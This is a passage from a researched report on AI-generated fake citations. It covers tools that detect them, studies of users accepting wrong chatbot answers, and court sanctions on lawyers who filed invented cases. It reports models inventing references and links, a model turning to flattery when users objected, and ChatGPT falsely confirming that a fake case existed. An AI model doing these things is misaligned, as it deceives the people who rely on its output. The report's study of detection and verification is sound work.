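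The guarantee does not cover errors in the index. In June 2023, a New York judge attached an invented case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to a ruling about the lawyers who had cited it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, both added the full text of the fake case. They also added links to the citations inside it, which led to more fake cases. Both companies removed the text within days, but until then a tool that matched citations against either database could have approved the fake case.

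Matching also cannot show that a record supports the sentence it follows. The model may put R1 after a statement it took from R2, or cite R1 correctly but overstate what the paper found.

Tay used an automatic verifier to check 100 references from two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind. It matched 93 to real works, 14 of them with small errors such as a wrong year, and marked seven as suspicious. Tay looked up those seven by hand and found that all were real. The result fits the tools' design, but the sample is small. If 3% of the tools' references were fake, a sample of 100 would still contain no fakes about one time in 20.

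### Checking references afterwards

A general chatbot offers no such protection, so its users need to check the references it writes. Several free programs extract the references from a document and look them up in scholarly databases. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, compared five of them on 104 references that they had checked by hand. Of these references, 71 were sound and 33 had problems, including wrong titles, mismatched authors and works that nobody could find.

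| Program | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

HalRef's flags were no more accurate than flags placed at random, which would have been correct about 32% of the time because 32% of the references had problems. The developer built HalRef for papers in the layout of one group of conferences, which may partly explain this result.

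A pass from RefChecker was much more informative than a flag. Of the 36 references it passed, 35 were sound. With the same error rates on 1,000 references, 10 of them fake, it would catch nearly all the fakes but also flag about 500 real references, so 98% of its flags would be wrong. Even so, the user would have only half the list to check by hand. These rates come from just three documents, one of which contained 26 of the 33 problem references, so they could be quite different elsewhere. Badalova and Mayr blame many of the errors on faulty extraction of references from PDF files and on gaps in the databases, and they recommend checking every flagged reference by hand.

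Other tools check web links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links in reports from ten models and research agents. A research agent is a system that runs many searches and writes a long report from them. Rao and colleagues counted a link as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of the page. A real page that has since gone offline therefore counts as invented if the archive never saved it.

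By this measure, between 3% and 13% of the links were invented. Google's research agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rate and averaged 113 links per report. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its links, although 10.1% were dead, mostly because real pages had disappeared.

The team then gave three models a small program, urlhealth, that tests links and looks up dead ones in the archive. The models could use the results to correct their answers.

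| | Dead links without the program | Dead links with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The paper also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were probably invented, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.6% in the table. The improvement is large by either figure. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked automatic visits or required payment. When the researchers tried a sample of these in an ordinary browser, 89% led to an existing page.

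A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, used the same program but kept proposing links that the program had marked as dead, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction. Even when a model uses the program well, a working link shows only that a page exists, and the page may be about something else.

Legal citations need a more thorough check, because a real case can still be bad authority for an argument. Liu and colleagues, whose counts of false citations by free ChatGPT models appear above, also built LePhantomCite, a test of citation checking. It has 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, many with planted errors. They tested GPT-5 as an agent that could search legal databases and the web before giving a verdict.

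| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case | 97.1% |
| The case does not support the argument | 84.0% |
| The quotation is not exact | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The agent did badly on page numbers because free databases often leave out the official ones. It also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, all filed before AI writing tools were common. The 84% for unsupported arguments is the most useful result, since a database lookup cannot detect that error. These figures do not show how many correct citations the agent flagged, which was the bigger problem with the academic programs.

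People still often quote older error rates for commercial legal research products. UNC Law Library's post, for example, gives 17% to 33%, from a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues. Those figures describe an earlier generation of products and are now mainly of historical interest. LePhantomCite is newer, but it tests general AI models rather than the research assistants that Westlaw and Lexis sell, so it cannot show how much those assistants have improved.

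### Grounding detectors

Grounding detectors, such as the optional one in Microsoft's filtering system, check an answer against a supplied document. In an example from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, a patient is named Jane in the source but Kevin in the summary. The detector marks "Kevin" as unsupported, and an optional correction feature changes it to "Jane". If the mistake were in the source, the same feature would replace a correct name with a wrong one. Microsoft therefore tells customers to make sure their sources are accurate and up to date. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*, the company does not promise that corrected text is accurate, only that it matches the source documents better.

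Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a detector that scores each answer for grounding (whether the source supports it) and relevance (whether it addresses the question). AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* gives an example in which a user asks for the capital of Japan, and the source states that London is the capital of the UK and Tokyo the capital of Japan. "The capital of Japan is London" gets a low grounding score, while "The capital of UK is London" gets a low relevance score. The customer sets a threshold from 0 to 0.99 for each score, and the detector blocks any answer that scores below either one.

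AWS offers two versions of its grounding detector, and the same answer can score differently in each. The older version lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences. A score of 0.7 therefore does not mean a 70% chance that the answer is right. AWS advises customers who switch versions to retest their thresholds on their own data.

These detectors are trained models and make mistakes. *Position* (2026), a paper on certified correctness, argues that when a trained model does the checking, the result is only probable, however good the model is.

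*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, measured how often several detectors misjudged answers to questions about policy documents. It did not test the two detectors that Microsoft and AWS sell. One detector, MiniCheck, approved 195 of the 558 answers it should have rejected and rejected 177 of the 1,131 it should have approved. Many of the bad answers were only subtly wrong, because the researchers had made them by removing a necessary condition or reversing a claim.

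A detector with this error rate still provides some evidence. Suppose a draft contains 1,000 cited sentences, 300 of them unsupported, and the detector makes mistakes at MiniCheck's rates. It would pass about 590 supported sentences and 105 unsupported ones, so the unsupported share would fall from 30% of the draft's cited sentences to about 15% of those that pass.

### Automated Reasoning checks

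AWS also sells a tool that tests answers against formal rules. A company uploads a document, such as its staff handbook, and language models turn it into rules and variables. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a rule on parental leave: full-time employees who have worked for more than 12 months are eligible. An employee writes that she works full time and has been there for 18 months, and a chatbot tells her that she can take leave. The check has two steps:

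1. Language models translate the exchange into logic: full-time is true, months worked is 18, and the claim is that she is eligible.
2. A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of logical statements, tests the claim against the rules. Here it finds that the claim must be true, so the result is "valid".

If the rules contradict the claim, the result is "invalid". If the claim could be true or false depending on something the exchange leaves out, the result is "satisfiable". The tool only reports its findings, and the customer's application does any blocking or rewriting of the answer.

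A solver can find cases that a language model misses. In an example from An and colleagues, a pensioner with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to enter a park in the low season, and a chatbot answers no. A pensioner usually pays $35.75, including a discount, a fee and tax. But the park also sells credits at a reduced price, and using them brings the total to just under $35.34, even though it shrinks the discount. The solver found this combination and returned "satisfiable". Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 had both accepted the chatbot's answer, with plausible but faulty reasoning.

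#### What the 99% covers

In a test by An and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, AWS's Automated Reasoning checks tool recognised 15 of every 100 correct answers. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", which a customer could take to mean that the tool recognises 99 of every 100.

Their paper does report a figure above 99%, for soundness, which it defines as 100% minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. The tool wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, so its soundness was 99.4%. The table compares the tool with two imaginary tools and with a panel of three language models that approved an answer only if all three agreed.

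| | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 99.4% |
| Panel of three language models | 366 | 30 | 7.6% | 98.2% |
| Tool that approves nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 100% |
| Tool that approves everything | 1,131 | 558 | 33% | 67% |

A tool can raise its soundness score by withholding approval, as An and colleagues acknowledge. Soundness also depends on how many answers are wrong to begin with. If a chatbot were wrong once in 100 answers, a tool that approved everything would have 99% soundness. Accuracy is usually defined as the share of all decisions that are right, and by that measure AWS's tool scored 42.4%.

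An and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a company with thousands of conversations a day wants to know how often a customer will receive a wrongly approved answer. When the tool withholds approval, the chatbot can revise its answer or pass the question to a member of staff. That is a reasonable way to run customer service, but someone who sees an answer marked "valid" needs to know what share of approvals are wrong. In this test, it was about one in 18.

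The language models generated the rules used in the test, and no human reviewed them. In a small case study on an airline's refund policy, several hours of human review raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44, and reduced the number of wrong answers approved from two to none out of 18. The reviewers had used some of the test questions in their review, so performance on new questions could be worse.

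#### Where translation can fail

The solver's result is only as reliable as the translation. According to AWS's documentation, the translation may contain errors, while the solver's reasoning is mathematically sound. If the models turned "18 weeks" into 18 months, the solver would reason validly from the wrong figure and conclude that the parental leave rule covers someone who is not eligible.

Errors can also make the tool reject correct answers. An employee may write that she has worked for two years when the variable counts months. Unless the variable's description includes an instruction to convert years into months, the models may enter the wrong number or none, and the tool will not confirm that she qualifies.

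Several models translate each exchange separately, and the tool compares the results to catch such errors. AWS calls the share of models that agree a "confidence" score. In the test, the tool approved an answer only if all three models agreed. Compared with using a single translation, this cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169. Agreement does not prove that a translation is right, because all three models can make the same mistake.

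The tool does not check statements that have no matching variable in its rules. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the rules allow late homework with a doctor's note but have no variable for whether the note is genuine, the result may be "valid".

The source document can be ambiguous too. The airline's policy offered a refund for a delay of at least five hours but left unclear whether a passenger who took the delayed flight could also claim one. *FOL-Proof* (2026) proposes certifying a translation if it is logically equivalent to at least one acceptable reading of the original sentence. This would catch a translation that fits no acceptable reading, but it could still certify either interpretation of the refund rule, and only the airline knows which one it meant.

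### Conformal factuality

Conformal factuality deletes doubtful claims from an answer until the risk that a false one remains is no higher than a rate chosen in advance. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced the method and tested it with GPT-4:

1. The model answers a question and splits its answer into separate claims.
2. The system scores each claim. In the most successful version, the model answers the question five more times, and the score is the number of those answers that repeat the claim.
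3. The system deletes every claim that scores below a threshold and joins the rest into a shorter answer.

To set the threshold, people first check the claims in a set of sample answers, called the calibration set. For each answer, they find the lowest threshold that would leave only correct claims. Suppose the lowest safe thresholds for nine sample answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. A company that wants 80% of its answers to be free of errors would use the eighth-lowest value, 0.70.

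This works because a new question also has a lowest safe threshold, though nobody knows what it is. If the question comes from the same source as the nine samples, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the ten possible places when ranked with theirs. In eight of those places it is no higher than 0.70, so the filtered answer has at least an 80% probability of being correct.

In general, if α is the allowed error rate and n is the number of sample questions:

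1 − α ≤ probability that every remaining claim is correct ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The theorem requires α to be at least 1/(n + 1). A company that wants 99% of its answers to be free of errors therefore needs at least 99 sample questions with checked answers.

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers for each of three tasks. For short biographies, only about a quarter of GPT-4's answers were free of errors. The method raised this to about 80% by deleting roughly half the claims. For questions people had typed into Google, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, deleting only a tenth of the claims produced a similar gain.

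The guarantee holds on average over many questions. A rate of 80% could mean 95% for the two thirds of questions that concern famous people and 50% for the rest. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeated the experiment, calibrating on a different random half of their data each time, the share of correct answers typically varied by about nine percentage points. They expect this variation to shrink with larger calibration sets.

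#### When new questions differ

The mathematical assumption is exchangeability, which means that the sample questions and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order, so nothing sets the new question apart. A company breaks this assumption if it calibrates on questions about well-known businesses but its customers ask about obscure ones. Replacing the model that writes the answers can also break it, even if the questions stay the same.

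In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set thresholds using claims written by GPT-4, then tested them on answers from a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The share of error-free answers could fall below the promised rate, most clearly in mathematics.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced some of the true claims in the answers with plausible false ones, and the share of error-free answers dropped sharply. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration set brought the share back up, but the threshold became so strict that many more answers were left empty. An empty answer counts as correct because it contains no false claims, so they propose reporting how many answers still contain at least one claim, along with how many are correct.

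They also found that small models trained to judge whether one text supports another did the scoring at least as well as language models, with less than a hundredth of the computing.

### The five citations, tool by tool

Suppose the draft with five citations has three faults. The second citation names a real paper but gives the wrong co-authors, the third cites a real paper for a claim that paper does not make, and the fifth cites an invented work. A harm filter would pass all three. The table shows how each fact-checking tool would probably handle them.

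| | Invented work | Wrong co-authors | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation matching | Prevented, unless the index contains a fake record | Prevented, unless the record is wrong | Survives |
| Reference checker | Usually flagged, along with many real works | Often flagged | Survives |
| Link checker | Flagged if its link is dead | Survives | Survives |
| Grounding detector | Flagged if the user supplies the other papers | Flagged if the supplied text lists the authors | Usually flagged |
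| Automated Reasoning checks | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Conformal factuality | Deleted if its score is too low | Deleted if its score is too low | Deleted if its score is too low |

Automated Reasoning checks are poorly suited to this task because no company's rules list every published work. A law firm might require its lawyers to cite only works from the past ten years. If the invented citation has a recent date, the tool could mark it valid under that rule.

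With conformal factuality, a claim's score depends on how consistently the model repeats it. An invented title may change with each answer and score low, while a misreading of a real paper may recur every time and score high. The overall guarantee can still hold, because it allows for errors in a set share of drafts, but it does not show whether a particular draft is one of them.

The grounding detector is the only tool in the table designed to catch the fault in the third citation, and it needs the text of the papers. AWS's version accepts at most 100,000 characters of source text, less than two 10,000-word articles, so the submitter would have to check the citations one or two at a time. While gathering the papers to upload, they would also find that the fifth one doesn't exist, before they had run the detector.

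## Why people submit AI output without checking it

Checking a claim means comparing it with a source independent of the model that produced it. For a citation, searching a library catalogue for the title would do. People may feel they have checked a draft when they have only reread it, asked the model again or trusted a disclaimer, none of which involves an independent source.

Rereading catches contradictions and clumsy sentences, but it doesn't expose an invented title that sounds real, and omissions are also hard to spot. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Yale study in which AI-written medical notes often left out important details, such as how long symptoms had lasted. The medical students in the study used the AI drafts to revise their own notes and generally kept up the quality of those notes, because they could compare the drafts with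 what they had already written.

Asking the same model again is unreliable because its new answer can repeat or justify the mistake. Axios reports on a Harvard study in which management consultants challenged answers they believed were wrong. The more they objected, the more the model's replies used persuasive tactics such as flattery.

A general disclaimer that the model can make mistakes appears with true and false answers alike, so readers cannot use it to tell which claims to check.

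### Experiments on following wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little scrutiny. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with hardly any scrutiny, and distinguishes this from deliberately handing a task to a tool such as a calculator.

The three experiments used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it answer some puzzles correctly and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others.

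The first experiment had 359 participants, 121 of whom had no chatbot:

| | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, set to be right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, set to be wrong | 31.5% |

Participants who had the chatbot consulted it on about half the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. This figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because some people would have reached the same tempting answer by themselves. The fall in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, because Shaw and Nave assigned people to the groups at random. Participants with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% on average, compared with 65%), even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

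The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed wrong answers about as often as those without a time limit (72.3% compared with 74.6%). However, when Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, they found that time pressure made people about 12 percentage points less likely to replace a wrong answer with the right one. People under time pressure did so in only 6.2% of cases.

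In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Because the money and the feedback came together, the experiment cannot show which of them helped. Even with both, participants followed most of the wrong answers.

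People who submit documents rarely get such quick feedback. Their task also differs from solving a puzzle, because careful thought alone cannot establish whether a cited work exists. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside aids, so the experiments measured how far people rely on a chatbot, not how often they would check it against another source.

### What people report about their own checking

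Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, surveyed 97 researchers and received 94 valid responses. Of the 75 respondents who use AI, 13 (17.3%) cite papers it suggests without reading them. Of all valid respondents, 41.5% admitted to copying BibTeX entries, which are ready-formatted references, without checking them, though this does not necessarily involve AI, since most respondents get their references from the "Cite" button in Google Scholar.

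The survey also found that 86.7% of respondents say they verify citations. Xu and colleagues suspect that respondents exaggerated, since many also said they copy references without checking them. Both answers could be true if people check references from a chatbot but trust those from Google Scholar. The sample was small and came partly from social media, so the percentages may not hold for researchers in general.

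An author might skip the check, expecting reviewers to do it. But 23 of the 30 reviewers in the survey do not check references thoroughly, and 24 have never suspected that one was fake. About three quarters of respondents consider peer review poor at catching citation errors, so few seem to be counting on reviewers.

The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG ran the largest workplace survey, questioning more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. According to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 66% rely on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy. The figure was 78% in KPMG's *Trust attitudes and use of AI China snapshot* (2025) and 51% in KPMG's *Trust attitudes and use of AI New Zealand snapshot* (2025). These are percentages of people who admit to the behaviour, so they do not measure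 how much AI output goes unchecked. Some people who say they evaluate answers may only reread them.

Desmarais (2025), in *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job dont trust*, reports from the same survey that nearly half of the workers who use AI do not trust it. If two thirds rely on AI output without evaluating it, some of them must also distrust it, so misplaced trust cannot be the whole explanation.

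A later report, *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* (Cawley, 2026), found that barely any workers verify what AI tells them, while another, *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026), found that 97% put human judgment first. Both findings can hold, because a person can begin with their own judgment, then ask a chatbot for supporting facts and never look them up.

### Authors who could not explain their papers

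Some people are unable to check a draft properly because they do not understand it. In August 2026, Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), chose ten papers that were due for rejection without a full review. He invited their authors to discuss them first. A Chinese-language news article, 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), describes what happened:

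| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| The author withdrew the paper, was too busy to talk or did not turn up | 3 |
| The author could not answer basic questions | 3 |
| The author could explain the main ideas but struggled with technical details | 3 |
| The author answered every question | 1 |

The basic questions included what problem the paper addressed, what its symbols meant and what results it claimed. One author could not find where the paper supported several key results from its abstract. Two authors who had failed the basic questions later sent written answers, and an AI-text detector rated both sets as 100% AI-written.

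None of the ten papers went on to full review. Even the author who answered every question had made a major error in one of the main conclusions, though the journal let that author correct the paper and resubmit it. Understanding a paper therefore lets an author check it, but does not guarantee that it is right.

The sample is tiny, and Shah chose it informally from papers that already looked weak, so it cannot show how common such authors are. The interviews also did not establish how much of each paper AI wrote. But the editors consider the problem serious enough to change their procedures. TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) criticizes authors who submit papers "with little understanding or reading" of them, and announces automated interviews for some submissions from January 2027.

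*greCAPTCHA* (Shah et al., 2026) describes the ability these authors lacked as the "capacity to verify", meaning the knowledge and reasoning needed to assess the claims, methods and evidence behind one's own contribution. The study tested 31 researchers, each on a paper of their own and on an unfamiliar one. 机器之心 reports that one participant had an AI explain the whole unfamiliar paper before the test but scored only 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own paper. This is one person's result, and the test may misjudge about one in five genuine authors.

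Other papers show signs that nobody read even the final version. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027, a major AI conference, that contained placeholders or statements about unfinished results. Several had captions with instructions to replace invented numbers with real measurements before submission. One abstract had a gap where its main findings should have been. Anyone who read the papers once would have seen these faults without needing an outside source. Shah cautions that the papers do not prove that AI was involved, although Tay notes that arXiv treats leftover placeholder data as a sign of unchecked AI output.

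### Lawyers with little time or support

Court records provide a larger collection of unchecked submissions. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, analysed 114 US cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that were known or suspected to come from AI. The cases involved 129 law firms and government offices:

| Size of firm | Number | Share |
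|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| More than 25 lawyers | 11 | 8.5% |
| Government office | 2 | 1.6% |

These shares do not prove that lawyers in small firms are more careless. Most law firms are small, so small firms would dominate the list even if every firm had the same error rate. A fair comparison would need the number of AI-assisted filings from firms of each size. The sample also contains only errors that an opponent or a court noticed.

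Pfefferkorn suggests that heavy caseloads and a lack of support make AI tools especially attractive to these lawyers and make it harder for them to check the output. In many cases, the lawyer had not understood that the tool could be wrong. But ignorance does not explain every case, since five lawyers appeared in more than one, including one who appeared in four within 30 days.

People without lawyers accounted for another 160 US cases in the same database. They may have no access to a paid legal database and little experience reading judgments, so checking is harder for them than for a lawyer.

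General warnings have not stopped people from submitting unchecked AI output. The American Bar Association, the main US lawyers' organisation, issued a formal opinion on the risks of generative AI in July 2024, and dozens of new cases followed. AI use was also growing, so the opinion may still have prevented some errors, but nobody knows how many cases there would have been without it.

### Whether visible filters create false trust

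A user who has seen a chatbot refuse some requests may assume that somebody has checked the answers it does give. Research on news headlines suggests how this could happen. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) put warnings on some false headlines but not others. In their first experiment, with 5,271 participants, the warnings modestly reduced belief in the labelled headlines. But participants who saw these warnings rated the unlabelled false headlines as more accurate than participants who saw no warnings did.

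In a second experiment, 1,568 participants said which headlines they would consider sharing. When no headlines carried warnings, participants would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When some false headlines carried warnings, the figure fell to 16.1% for those but rose to 36.2% for the false headlines without warnings. A warning on one claim can therefore make people less likely to share it, but also less careful with the unlabelled claims around it.

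The likely reason is that a missing warning is ambiguous. It can mean that a fact-checker approved the headline or that none has looked at it. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. Readers could then see that nobody had checked the unlabelled headlines.

Applying this to chat filters is an inference. The warnings in the experiments were about truth, whereas a content filter checks for harm, and users may understand the difference. Many users also rarely see a filter act. But the mistake would be worse with a chat filter, because passing a harm filter is almost no evidence that an answer is true. If fact-checkers look at many headlines, the absence of a warning is at least weak evidence that a headline is true.

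No published study appears to have directly tested whether seeing a chatbot block requests affects how often people check its answers. An experiment could let only one of two groups see the chatbot block some requests, then give both groups the same false answers and count how many people in each group look up the claims.

### How fewer errors can lead to less checking

Checking takes time now, while an error may cause much more trouble later or never be noticed. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to examine 2,530 suspicious references by hand. If they worked full-time, that is about an hour per reference, although these were difficult cases and they checked each one twice. Axios points out that double-checking can use up the time AI saved.

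Suppose that checking a document takes one hour and catches nine in ten faulty documents, and that sending out a faulty document does the submitter harm equivalent to losing 100 hours on average, including cases where nobody notices the fault. Checking is then worthwhile if more than about 1.1% of documents are faulty, because 1.1% × 0.9 × 100 hours is roughly one hour. All the numbers are invented, and the table assumes that people check only when it is worthwhile.

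| Faulty drafts | Average saving from a check | Do people check? | Faulty documents submitted, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18 hours | Yes | 20 |
| 5% | 4.5 hours | Yes | 5 |
| 1% | 0.9 hours | No | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 hours | No | 1 |

When a better model cuts the share of faulty drafts from 5% to 1%, the number of faulty submissions doubles, because people stop checking. The number falls again when the share of faulty drafts drops to 0.1%. Better models can therefore increase faulty submissions for a while, even if they eventually prevent most of them.

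Skipping the check can make sense for the submitter even when it is a bad choice overall. An invented case also wastes the time of the opposing lawyer and the judge, and may harm the client. If these people together lose another 100 hours per faulty document, and 1% of documents are faulty, a one-hour check saves 1.8 hours on average. Only 0.9 of those hours are the submitter's own, which is less than the hour the check takes, so the submitter still has no selfish reason to do it.

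Few people make this calculation, but experience can lead them to the same decision. Someone who checks 50 documents at the 1% level has about a 64% chance of finding no errors. After 50 hours without finding one, the next check will seem like a waste of time.

Some evidence supports this account. Axios cites a March 2026 paper which found that service workers failed to validate AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors, so an error had almost no consequences for them. Shaw and Nave's third experiment also fits, because participants rejected more wrong answers when they were paid for accuracy and were told of each mistake immediately. But neither study followed the same people as their AI tools improved, so neither shows that checking declines as errors become rarer. The rise in invented references in print does not show this either, because growing AI use could explain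 that rise.

If checking a document took five minutes instead of an hour and caught as many errors, it would be worth doing even when only one document in 1,000 was faulty. Current reference checkers raise too many false alarms to provide such a check reliably.

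## How courts, journals and clients treat the person who submits

A submitter who skips the check saves about an hour but leaves other people to bear much of the harm from any error. Courts, scientific publishers and some clients hold the submitter responsible under a common rule that whoever signs or hands in a document vouches for its content, whatever tool wrote it. The rule is older than chatbots, but judges are still working out how severe the penalties should be and who should share them.

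### What a signature means in court

In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry into the law before they make a legal argument, as LawNext's *Federal Judge Sanctions Morgan & Morgan Attorneys for AI-Generated Fake Cases* (2025) explains.

In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery applied the state's version of Rule 11 to the use of AI. A lawyer who files a brief certifies that its legal arguments "are warranted by existing law", and a fictitious case is not existing law. Lawyers may use AI if they verify what it produces. They can ask a paralegal to help check it, but they are still responsible for the result.

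The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. One of the passenger's lawyers got six nonexistent decisions from ChatGPT, including the *Varghese* case that later appeared in Westlaw and Lexis, and a colleague signed the brief. The first lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and got the answer yes. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He found bad faith partly because they kept defending the decisions after the airline's lawyers reported being unable to find them.

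The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing duties, such as competence and honesty towards courts, to generative AI. How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts may not need to reread every contract it summarises, but must check for false citations in anything intended for a court. The opinion is advice and does not bind judges.

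England's High Court took a similar position in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which it decided together with a case in which a solicitor had relied on his own client's legal research. Of the 45 authorities the solicitor cited, 18 did not exist. The judges held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, even when somebody else did the research. In *Ayinde* itself, they found sufficient grounds to start contempt proceedings against the barrister but referred her to her regulator instead, partly because she was inexperienced and there were open questions about how others had trained and supervised her.

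Some rule-makers now specify what filers must check. UNC Law Library cites a 2026 change to one US state's court rules that requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports that the database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December. According to the legal technology company Vaquill (2026), it listed 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

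Charlotin's database counts court decisions rather than faulty filings. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He leaves out mere allegations by an opponent, except for some rulings in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. The database cannot include errors that nobody noticed, and it will miss many that the parties corrected before a judge wrote about them.

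Even in the listed cases, AI use is often inferred. A snapshot from early 2026, when the total stood at 912, shows the 50 latest decisions, dated 9 to 23 January. For 44 of them, Charlotin lists the AI tool only as "implied". Courts in the snapshot rarely ordered anyone to pay. The table leaves out one case that involved a prosecutor.

| Outcome | Lawyers (21 decisions) | People without lawyers (28 decisions) |
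|---|---|---|
| Warning, alone or with another order | 5 | 16 |
| Fine or order to pay costs | 2 | 3 |
| Another outcome, such as a referral to the bar or a dismissed claim | 10 | 4 |
| None listed | 4 | 5 |

The large fines that make the news are therefore unusual. But two weeks is a short period, and some of these decisions only ordered the lawyer to explain the errors, so penalties may have followed.

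### How judges divide the blame

Several lawyers may work on a brief before it reaches a judge. One drafts it with AI, a partner approves it, and a local lawyer signs it because the others have no general licence to appear in that court. Judges in 2026 held all of them responsible but penalised them very differently.

| Ruling | Main penalty | Others involved |
|---|---|---|
| *Whiting v. City of Athens*, federal appeals court | Two lawyers: $15,000 each, plus the opponents' legal fees and double court costs | Client: no penalty |
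| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, federal court in Mississippi | Two lawyers who used AI: $3,500 and $2,500, and a two-year bar from the court | Two local lawyers who signed: $1,000 each |
| Federal court in Delaware | Two lawyers: $3,000 sanctions | Local lawyer: in breach, but not fined |
| *Leiske v. Kidd*, Delaware state court | Lawyer who signed: $2,500 | Law firm: no penalty |

The harshest of these rulings is the Sixth Circuit's *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn* (2026), which concerned three appeals in a dispute over a fireworks show. The judges found more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact. One brief cited *Jones v. Hamilton County* to show that people without lawyers are exempt from a particular type of sanction. A case of that name exists, but the brief gave the wrong year and page, and the court in that case had upheld a sanction of that type.

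The court asked the two lawyers who had written the briefs whether they had used AI and how they had checked the citations. They refused to answer and argued that the order was void because a clerk had signed it. The judges therefore never established whether AI was involved. They did not need to, because in their view no filing should contain a citation, whatever its source, that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified".

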